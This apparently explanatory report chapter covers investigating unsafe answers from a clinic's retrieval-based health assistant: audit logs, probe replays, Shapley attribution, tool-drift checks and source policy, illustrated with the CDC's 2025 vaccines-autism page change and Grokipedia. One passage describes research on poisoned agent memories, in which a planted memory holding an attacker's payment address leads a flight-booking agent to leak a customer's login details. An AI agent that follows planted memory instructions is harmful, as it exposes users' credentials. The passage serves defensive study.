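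*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends recording the version of the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for the search. If the clinics replace the model, the old and new similarity scores can't be compared, and the assistant may retrieve different pages even though nobody has edited them.

Deployers have to add most of this themselves. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that the standard retrieval method has no way to record which version of a document informed an answer.

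The clinics may later have to show the log to a supplier that has reason to doubt it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose including in each entry the hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The clinics could still alter an entry and recompute everything after it, but they couldn't do so without being detected if they had regularly lodged the latest hash with an outside timestamping service, as the paper also suggests.

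### Why a web link is not enough

A log that contains only the address of the agency's page doesn't preserve the page's content from that day. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that, among links in New York Times articles that still worked, 4 percent of those from 2019 and 25 percent of those from 2009 led to content that had drifted from what the reporter originally cited. A health page on a disputed subject may well change faster.

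Public archives such as the Internet Archive have copies of many pages, but far from all, and there are gaps in time between copies. Two identical copies of a page made a month apart don't show that it stayed the same in between, an issue Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2025) raise in *Coming Back Differently*. If the agency changed its page on a Tuesday and changed it back that Friday, monthly copies would not show the change, even though patients got the altered advice for three days.

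### Privacy, copyright and storage

A patient's question about a medicine is health information. Ojewale and colleagues advise deployers to log as little personal content as possible, using hashes and redacted summaries, and to keep any fuller records under stricter access. Hashes protect short questions poorly, because anyone can hash a list of likely questions and look for matches. The clinics can find the cause of a change from the probes alone, and they can keep the probes in full because these contain nothing about real patients. They need records of real conversations mainly to find out who received an unsafe answer. A patient number, the time, the answer and the hashes of the retrieved pages would usually be enough for that.

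Copyright restricts which sources the clinics may copy. Text written by US federal employees is generally not copyrighted, but medical journals and commercial drug databases are. A license to display passages from them may not include a right to archive those passages. Where the clinics can't keep a copy, they can store a hash of the text instead. If the publisher later produces an old version, the clinics can check whether it matches the hash, but they can't recreate the text from the hash.

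Text takes little space to store. A corpus of 20,000 pages at 10 kilobytes each takes up 200 megabytes. If 1 percent of the pages change each day and the clinics save only the new versions, the archive grows by less than a gigabyte a year.

### Replaying the probes

The clinics first compare the records from before and after the change. Their instructions, the tool's responses and the model's version name are the same as four weeks ago, and the hourly model check has raised no alarm. The remaining possible causes are the pages and the classifier. The supplier still offers both versions of the classifier.

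Next they run the probes on the current system, which should again give about 24 percent, and on the system with every component restored, which should give about 2 percent. If the restored system gives 9 percent, something has changed that the clinics did not record. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also stresses the need for reruns with nothing corrected, because an AI system may succeed on a second try anyway, and an investigator could then credit a repair that did nothing.

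Investigators who replay a run from a snapshot should compare the replay with the original run, not just with another replay, because even a careful snapshot can omit something important. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but when tools failed 20 percent of the time, they behaved differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that as well, all 24 matched. The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final result.

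Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the clinics have to compare the share of unsafe answers across several hundred replies. They then run the probes twice more, restoring only the pages and then only the classifier. The four runs give these invented results:

| Unsafe answers | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old pages | 2% | 3% |
| New pages | 10% | 24% |

The agency's new page lists the amounts of acetaminophen that can cause poisoning, and in some drafts the model presents them as safe limits. The old classifier blocked most of these drafts, but the new one, which the supplier had adjusted to block fewer harmless medical answers, lets many through. With the old pages, the model wrote few such drafts, so the choice of classifier made little difference.

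### Dividing a joint effect

The total rise is 24 − 2 = 22 points. The new pages alone add 10 − 2 = 8 points, and the new classifier alone adds 3 − 2 = 1 point. The remaining 13 points (22 − 8 − 1) come from an interaction between the two, which appears only when both changes are present.

Restoring one component at a time gives different figures. Unsafe answers fall by 21 points if the clinics restore the pages (24 to 3) and by 14 if they restore the classifier (24 to 10). These drops add up to 35 points, more than the whole rise, because each includes the full effect of the interaction between the two changes. Shah describes the same double-counting when two steps cause a failure only in combination, and corrects it with the Shapley value.

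The Shapley value comes from economic theory, where, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, its purpose was to divide fairly a gain that several producers had made together. It averages what each component adds over every order in which the changes could have happened. Here there are two orders. If the pages change first, they add 8 points and the classifier then adds 14 (10 to 24). If the classifier changes first, it adds 1 point and the pages then add 21 (3 to 24). The averages are:

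Pages: (8 + 21) ÷ 2 = 14.5 points

Classifier: (14 + 1) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points

The two shares add up to 22 points. Each component gets the effect it has alone plus half of the 13-point interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, chosen because it treats both components alike, and no experiment could confirm it. With 435 independent answers in each of the four runs, sampling error would also make each share uncertain by nearly 3 points in either direction.

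Shah tested the method on a simulated process in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. But the paper tests the method only on artificial cases like this one, where the right answer was known. The number of runs needed also doubles with each changed component, from four runs for two components to 32 for five, so Shah samples some of the possible orders at random.

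If the supplier had already retired the old classifier, the clinics could not have obtained the 10 percent figure. They would still have known the 2 and 24 percent figures from their logs, and they could have obtained the 3 percent figure by sending stored drafts to the new classifier. They would then have known that the classifier alone added 1 point, but they could not have divided the other 21 between the pages and the interaction. An overlap period is therefore useful for investigating a change as well as preparing for one.

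### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

The pages account for 14.5 of the 22 points, or about two-thirds, but the agency does not necessarily deserve two-thirds of the blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that Shapley values can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to a joint task, whereas moral responsibility also depends on knowledge and intention.

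Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a formula that takes account of knowledge and cost. In simplified form:

blame = *d* × (*N* − *c*) ÷ *N*

Here *d* is how much the party expected, or should have expected, that acting differently would reduce the chance of the bad outcome. The extra cost of acting differently is *c*, and *N* sets how far that cost counts as an excuse. The agency had never heard of the assistant, so its *d* and its blame are both close to zero. The moderation service probably knew that its new classifier passed more drafts about large doses. If it should have expected that warning its customers would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and the warning cost almost nothing, its blame is close to 0.10. The service is then more to blame than the agency, although its causal share is about half the agency's.

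The formula works poorly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish anyway, so each one's *d* is near zero and nobody seems blameworthy. To address this, they consider how hard it would have been for the group to coordinate, then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. Suppliers and deployers could coordinate fairly easily through change notices, so as a group they may deserve more blame than any of them would alone.

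The clinics have no share in the Shapley split because it compares old and new versions, and they changed nothing during those four weeks. But they connected the page to the classifier and offered the result to patients.

### Comparing a tool with its past responses

The clinics can compare a tool's current responses with earlier ones even if it runs on its maker's computers and they can't restore an old version. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this. When the clinics approve a tool, software sends it a set of test requests (up to 512 in the experiments) and stores the responses. Before later use, the software repeats a random selection of the requests and measures how much the responses have changed, ignoring details that always vary, such as timestamps. If the responses have changed too much, the software blocks the tool's use.

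Chen and colleagues also repeated fixed requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. The recorded version of every server stayed the same, yet seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation. Three of these supplied weather information, so the changes were legitimate. Another recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its responses moved steadily further from the original ones, reaching the maximum distance by day 55. The other three worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled software under the same version numbers, because the software depended on a library with no fixed version. The researchers had not recorded which version of the library they started with, so they couldn't say exactly what had changed.

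Another tool appeared to change only because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer. The clinics should rule out such mistakes before they complain to a supplier.

The method can detect only changes that its test requests trigger. In one experiment, the researchers replaced four servers with altered copies and gave an AI agent 16 tasks. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. Every run scored 100 percent on the benchmark's measure of task success, so the errors could not have been detected from that score. The errors that remained with the check all came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the alteration. Similarly, if the clinics' test requests all specified a plain over-the-counter product, the clinics would miss a change to the default for requests that don't specify one.

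The check will pass a tool that was already faulty when the clinics approved it, or one that returns correct labels while secretly sending patients' questions to someone else. Chen and colleagues applied one fixed setting to their own eleven-week data and found that it would have refused only three of the seven changed tools, mainly because some had just one test request. A refused change may also be legitimate. Drug labels are frequently updated for good reasons, so a pharmacist would often have to approve new reference responses.

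### A control set for the moderation service

The clinics can check whether the moderation service has changed without replaying the whole assistant, because they regularly send the service a fixed set of control texts. If the scores for these texts move by more than they do in ordinary repeats, the service has changed. If the scores stay the same while refusals rise, the cause is probably in the drafts.

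Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set for public rankings that use Perspective. The organizers would rescore this set whenever they add a model, and if its scores had changed, they would rescore every earlier model too. The clinics could likewise rescore a control set before each round of probes. If its scores have changed, they should also rescore the stored drafts from earlier rounds before comparing refusal rates.

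The control set should cover every category of harm that the clinics use, because an update can change scores more in some categories than in others. By the measure Pozzobon and colleagues used, Perspective's scores for threats shifted about four times as much as its scores for flirtation. A set containing only texts about violence would show little about a change in how overdoses are scored. A control set can show that two versions differ, but not which is better.

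### Changes that survive in memory

Some assistants store notes from earlier conversations and reuse them. If the clinics' assistant noted a wrong maximum dose while the new page was in use, it might repeat the figure after the clinics restored the old page. An investigator who replayed only the corpus and the classifier would find no cause.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace an AI agent's harmful actions to individual memories. They return the agent to a saved point just before it acts, then let it continue twice, once with its memories intact and once after a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction. If the harm occurs only with the original memory, that memory is probably the cause. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because a single run may differ by chance.

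In the paper's example, an agent that books flights has retrieved five memories. One looks suspicious by the usual measures but is harmless. The agent leaks the customer's login details because of a different memory, which looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address.

Replaying every memory during a live conversation would be too slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results. When used as a defense, the system added about 1.5 seconds per task. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless memories, it caught 55 to 73 percent of the harmful ones, depending on the benchmark. It can therefore narrow a search but would miss many harmful memories. Because it tests one memory at a time, it also can't detect harm that requires two memories together. The experiments used memories that attackers had planted, so it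 is unclear how well the method would trace an ordinary supplier's update.

### Responding to the alarm

The clinics should start protecting patients before the full investigation ends. As soon as the alarm is confirmed, the assistant can stop answering questions about doses and refer them to a pharmacist.

After the replays, the clinics can decide what to restore using the figures for restoring one source at a time, although those figures were misleading for dividing the effect between sources. Restoring the old pages would reduce unsafe answers from 24 to 3 percent, while restoring the old classifier would reduce them only to 10 percent. The clinics should therefore restore the pages first, then the old classifier if the supplier still offers it. If they have no good copy of a source, they can suspend it. They should also delete or correct any memories the assistant saved in the meantime,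 and repeat the probes before turning the dose answers back on.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that the log record when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what they still had to do.

The clinics still have a duty to tell patients. They can search their log for conversations that used the new page after the new classifier arrived, and check which answers were unsafe. Someone who received a dangerous dose needs a phone call that day. For others, a message with the earlier advice and the correct advice may be enough. If the clinics kept no record of which patient got which answer, they can only publish a general warning, which many affected patients will never see.

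The clinics should also send both suppliers the dates and versions, and a few probes with their old and new results. None of this requires patient data. The moderation service can warn its other customers, who may have the same problem without knowing it. The agency has done nothing wrong, but it may be willing to label the poisoning amounts more clearly.

### The cost of freezing a source

Once the clinics restore the old page, urgent corrections from the agency, such as a lower maximum dose, will reach patients only after somebody approves them.

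A rough calculation shows how much the speed of that approval matters. Suppose that in a typical year the agency makes two urgent corrections and one edit that leads to harmful answers. Without a freeze, the harmful edit reaches about 420 patients, as in the earlier example of weekly tests. With a permanent freeze and careful review, it reaches nobody, but each day of delay exposes 120 patients to outdated advice, 60 for each correction. If the review takes one day, the freeze is clearly better. At three and a half days the two policies expose about the same number of patients, and beyond that the freeze does more harm than it prevents. This calculation treats every exposure as equally serious, which is unrealistic. If one correction concerned a fatal dose, even a one-day delay might be too long.

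The clinics can reduce this risk by using software to compare the live page with the frozen copy every hour, without using the live page in answers, and alert a pharmacist to any difference. If the difference involves a dose or a safety warning, the assistant can stop answering that question until the pharmacist has read the new text. This keeps patients from receiving unreviewed or outdated information, but they have to phone the clinic instead, and they need another number to call when it is closed.

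## When a change in a source makes the AI system's answer wrong

The clinics froze the agency's page because they had judged the new answers unsafe. That judgment required more than their probe set, which shows only that answers have changed.

A pharmacist can check a dose in minutes, but it is harder to decide which answer is right when a national health agency reverses its position on a politically charged question, as the CDC did in November 2025.

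### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 19, 2025, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism began with the statement that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". Below this, in large type, was the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism." According to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, the page has since that day begun with "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The stated reason is that studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism.

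The CDC kept the old heading but added an asterisk. In a note at the bottom, it explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, was a doctor whose vote had helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. become health secretary. In a September 2026 copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the asterisk leads instead to a remark that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, so readers can no longer learn from the page why the heading is still there.

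The agency cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish, to justify the new text. It argues that the old statement lacked evidence and that health agencies had used it to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, called the edit "a common-sense update". But according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials told reporters that political appointees at HHS had devised the change without the agency's own specialists, who normally reviewed such edits. Kennedy later said he had personally ordered the change.

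The new text contradicts the scientific evidence. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted by CBS News, counted more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. One of the largest followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no significant difference in autism between those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and those who had not (KEYT, *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines*, 2025). The revised page cited no new research (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). HHS promised on the page to investigate, but nine months later its research had not yet produced evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, 2026).

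Some sentences on the page are still accurate. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The CDC also acknowledges that expert reviews found no association for MMR and rated the strength of that evidence as high. But it is misleading to conclude that a claim has no basis in evidence because studies have not excluded every possible effect. No study can do that, so by this standard nobody could call any medicine safe. An assistant could summarize the page faithfully, with a correct citation for every sentence, and still leave a parent with a false impression.

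### The effect on readers and on chatbots

CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier, were less inclined to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less. The findings come from a study published in *Science* in 2026, for which Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues surveyed 2,989 adults in the United States. One group read the old text, another read the new text and a control group read neither. The effect was similar across political views. The study measured intentions, not actual vaccinations, and participants read the text itself, not a chatbot's summary of it.

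Nobody seems to have published a test of the same chatbot before and after the change. Before the change, GPT-4 said there was "no credible scientific evidence" for a link between vaccines and autism, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test at a University of Pennsylvania research center almost a year after the change. ChatGPT still answered that, on the best available evidence, the measles vaccine does not cause autism.

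Those tests used different models and questions, so they can't measure the effect of the page, though they show no sign that ChatGPT's answers reversed. The change to the source is well documented, but its effect on AI answers is not. Controlled retrieval experiments make an effect plausible, especially for a system that relies on a few official pages. The clinics could check whether the change affects their own assistant by rerunning their probes with each version of the page.

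Newspapers reported the CDC's edit the next day. A deployer that followed the news then had to decide what its assistant should tell parents.

### Following the competent authority

A clinic could tell its assistant to follow whatever the responsible public agency publishes. The vaccine page makes this policy look worse than it is. An agency employs specialists, sees safety reports from the whole country and answers to courts and legislators. It is also sometimes right to change its advice. In July 1999 the CDC recommended suspending the use of a rotavirus vaccine after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and an assistant that stuck to the old advice would have put babies at risk. A deployer that overrules agencies whenever it disagrees may also have commercial or political motives, whereas anyone can check whether it has followed a named authority.

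America.gov is a US government chatbot of this kind. Gounder reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the White House launched it in September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

A policy of following the CDC produces the wrong answer on vaccines and autism. An assistant with that policy would have started telling parents on November 19 that a link was an open question, although the evidence had not changed.

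It is also unclear which authority to follow. Health authorities in Europe, Britain, Canada and Mexico stood by the old statement, according to a scientist quoted by KRDO. Massachusetts encouraged residents to rely on state sources instead of federal ones, so a clinic in Boston had two public authorities with opposite positions. Other federal health pages on autism and vaccines still had their old text on the afternoon after the change, so an assistant's answer could have depended on which page its software retrieved.

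The policy could be defended by reading the "competent" authority as the CDC's scientific staff, who had not changed their minds. That reading is fair, but it requires deployers to find out how an agency made each edit. The new text appeared at the same web address as the old one, and only reporters' sources revealed who had written it.

Ratings of whole websites don't capture the difference either. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims and rated the credibility of the sites each one cited. Their method counts government websites as credible, so citing the revised page would have improved an assistant's score. They also checked whether the assistants' statements matched the cited sources, and an assistant that repeated the CDC's new text would have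 passed that check.

### Following the weight of evidence

A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism is asking about vaccines, not the CDC. The facts about vaccines did not change between November 18 and November 20, so on this view the answer should not have changed either. A clinic that follows the evidence is protected from political pressure on an agency by any party.

An assistant that follows this policy gives the right answer about vaccines, and can be more exact than the CDC's old page was. It could explain that the evidence is strongest for MMR and that researchers have done less work on some other infant vaccines individually. It could add that a large Danish study of vaccines containing aluminum found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. The CDC mentions that finding on its revised page, but then emphasizes a less reassuring figure from the study's supplement.

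Somebody has to weigh the evidence, and a clinic with two doctors can't review 40 studies, so it would rely on a body such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. The clinic would still be following an authority, though one it has chosen for its methods. If the clinic leaves the weighing to the language model, the result depends on how the developer trained the model, which neither the clinic nor the patient can inspect.

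Evidence can also be limited when a warning is most urgent. There were few reports of bowel obstruction when the CDC acted in 1999, and an assistant that waited for large studies would have waited too long. Under a sensible version of this policy, the assistant would therefore take an agency's new safety warning seriously before the evidence is complete, provided that the agency has some new evidence, which the CDC did not have in November 2025.

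### Reporting the position and the disagreement

The remaining option is to tell the parent what the CDC claims and who disputes it. Many parents will have heard about the revised page, and an assistant that never mentions it may seem evasive or out of date. This option also suits questions where regulators disagree about real but inconclusive findings. For acetaminophen in pregnancy, the clinics' assistant could report the FDA's warning, the European position and the reassuring results of later research, then refer the patient to her doctor.

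The wording of an answer about vaccines can mislead even when each statement is true. Suppose the assistant says that the CDC considers a link possible but many pediatricians disagree. Both statements are true, but a parent would reasonably conclude that the experts are divided. The CDC's name may also make the claim more persuasive. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

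A better answer would start with the evidence:

> Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. Since November 2025 the CDC has claimed on its website that a link is possible, but it cited no new research, and health authorities in other countries disagree.

This seems the best available answer to the vaccine question. It gives the parent the right conclusion and explains the conflict she may have read about. But Böhm and colleagues found that the CDC's wording alone made vaccines seem riskier, and a short rebuttal may not cancel that effect. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with this answer as a fourth version.

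### Grokipedia

Obscure subjects may have no competent authority and very little evidence, so the choice of source matters more. Grokipedia is an example because people disagree about whether it is reliable at all. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025 with 885,279 articles. AI writes them, partly from Wikipedia material, and Musk presents Grokipedia as a remedy for Wikipedia's alleged left-wing bias, as Fortune (2025) reports. Critics object to its content, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* mentions ideological justifications for slavery and a claim that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis.

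In January 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* adds that ChatGPT mostly cited it on obscure topics, not widely discussed ones such as HIV and AIDS. Some answers repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that The Guardian had already refuted. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a variety of public sources and perspectives.

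A dozen or so questions chosen by a newspaper can't show how often ChatGPT relies on Grokipedia. The pattern is still worrying, because users are least likely to notice mistakes about obscure topics. OpenAI's stated aim of drawing on a variety of perspectives is respectable, and a company could defend including an encyclopedia that many people distrust. But OpenAI didn't explain in its reply what would disqualify a source, and wanting a variety of perspectives doesn't justify repeating a refuted claim about a living person.

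Grokipedia later became less reliable without changing, because its updates stopped in April 2026. In August, according to Klonick and DiResta, its articles still described SpaceX as a private company and the actor Vincent Pastore as alive.

An answer based on the SpaceX article was correct in April and became wrong on the day of the share sale. Comparing the source with a stored copy can't reveal this kind of fault, so a deployer has to check when the source was last revised, or regularly check a few facts that are likely to change against another source. The revision date is easy to find on Wikipedia, which has a public edit history. If a publisher shows no dates, the deployer has a good reason not to use the source for anything current.

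### Reddit and invisible source skew

Sometimes an answer changes because the AI company stops using a source that hasn't changed. This probably explains why Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell 86 percent in August 2026, as described earlier. If ChatGPT had kept citing Reddit as often as before, its total number of citations would have had to grow about sevenfold within weeks for Reddit's share to fall this much, so it almost certainly cited Reddit less.

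Nobody has shown that the answers became worse, and counting citations can't show whether they did. Many people on Reddit compare their experiences of chemotherapy. A patient who wants to know what a treatment feels like may have lost useful accounts, while one who asks about a dose may be better off without strangers' advice.

Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for the wider pattern, in which routine decisions at AI companies gradually shape what the public learns, and users cannot see or challenge those decisions. The decisions concern which sources a system retrieves (their example is Reddit), which ones somebody maintains (Grokipedia) and which data a company acquires for training. For the last, they describe Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a failed carrier, including about 100 million emails. Each decision may be sensible on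 its own, and none requires anyone to plant false information.

Klonick and DiResta don't claim that a neutral mix of sources exists, though the word "skew" suggests one. They accept that newspapers and libraries were never neutral, but argue that a reader could at least see who had made the choice. Their complaint is therefore mainly about secrecy, and it applies even if OpenAI's change improved every answer. It doesn't cover the CDC's page, where a government made the decision and the press exposed it within a day. A deployer that published a list of its sources and logged every change could avoid invisible source skew completely and still give parents the CDC's false claim.

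### A practical test of fault

A test of fault has to start with accuracy. An answer is faulty if it contradicts the best evidence available when the assistant gave it. By this standard, an assistant that presented the CDC's new text as fact was wrong, even if its deployer had promised to follow the CDC and named the source. If later research established a link, answers that denied one in 2025 would still not be faulty.

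Checking for accuracy can't settle which sources an assistant should use on chemotherapy experiences, or how it should present the arguments over abortion. On these questions, holding the deployer to its own published source policy is fairer. Suppose the clinics have announced that their assistant takes its advice on pregnancy only from two named medical bodies. If a new default in their search software adds a campaign group's page, an answer based on that page is a fault even if a reasonable person could defend it. The policy has to be specific enough to exclude some sources. OpenAI's aim of using varied sources and perspectives would permit either using Grokipedia or removing it.

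Users such as the patient should also be able to see which page an answer relies on and when its publisher last revised it. If the advice has reversed since last week, the assistant should tell her, because she may be comparing it with what a friend heard from the same assistant. In November 2025, an assistant answering a parent needed to mention that the CDC had changed its position and that others disputed the change, because a citation to the CDC alone would have looked as trustworthy as it had the day before.

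Finally, people need a way to contest the AI system's answer, because challenging the source can take too long. The law that the CDC invoked for its edit also allows the public to request corrections, and Larson (2025), a researcher with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, did so four days after the change. Larson raised 24 points, including that 42 parents out of 77 were the basis for the claim that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines. The claim was still on the page in September 2026. The CDC (2026) did not answer requests from October and November 2024 about other guidance until April 2026, when it replied that they no longer applied because it had since changed the guidance.

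The clinics can act much faster than the agency. A patient or doctor who reports a bad answer should reach someone who can remove a source from the assistant that day, and should get a reply with reasons. As an open publisher, the agency owes the clinics at most notice of its edits, so the clinics can't make their patients wait for the agency to correct those edits.

These conditions aren't equally important. A false answer about a vaccine is a fault even if the clinics disclosed it well. The clinics' conduct matters more in deciding how much blame they deserve. If their assistant repeated the CDC's new text on the evening of November 19, they could hardly have prevented the error without a frozen copy. If it was still repeating the text a month later, after national news coverage and several complaints, they were negligent.

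If the assistant's answer about acetaminophen changes from reassurance to a flat warning that the drug causes autism, the assistant is at fault because the evidence doesn't support that claim. The change is not a fault, even though the probes would trigger an alarm, if the assistant reports that US and European regulators disagree, names both, describes the later research and follows the clinics' published policy.

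### Who may set the source policy

A clinic's doctors can legitimately choose the sources for its assistant because they already answer for the advice patients receive there, and a licensing board can question them about it. A software company that sells the same assistant to hundreds of clinics could offer a standard list, but a doctor at each clinic should approve it and hear about any changes.

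The company that runs a general chatbot chooses its sources, and no professional body endorses the choice. *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, by Luxembourg's media regulator ALIA, argues that AI companies exercise "a form of editorial control" over answers through decisions that users mostly can't see. One possible response is to classify chatbots such as ChatGPT as very large search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. The companies would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and could face large fines. They would still choose their own sources, but a regulator could make them justify the choice.

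Governments have a weaker claim to choose the sources themselves. If US law had required every health assistant to follow the CDC, Kennedy's order would have changed all their answers at once, and parents could not have found an assistant that contradicted it. A government may limit its own chatbot to official sources, as long as users know about the limit.

Public trust is a poor guide too. *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 52 percent of Americans surveyed were at least somewhat confident in the CDC's information about vaccine safety, and that people were more willing to accept guidance from the American Medical Association, a doctors' organization. A deployer might reasonably cite the association for that reason, but public trust doesn't make its claims accurate.

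Users could set part of the policy. ALIA suggests giving a chatbot standing instructions to cite its sources, flag uncertainty or present several points of view. A company could also let users choose which publications it uses for topics like abortion or immigration. A health assistant shouldn't offer that choice for medical facts, because a parent who picked only sources that blame vaccines would get the same false answer as a parent whose assistant followed the CDC.
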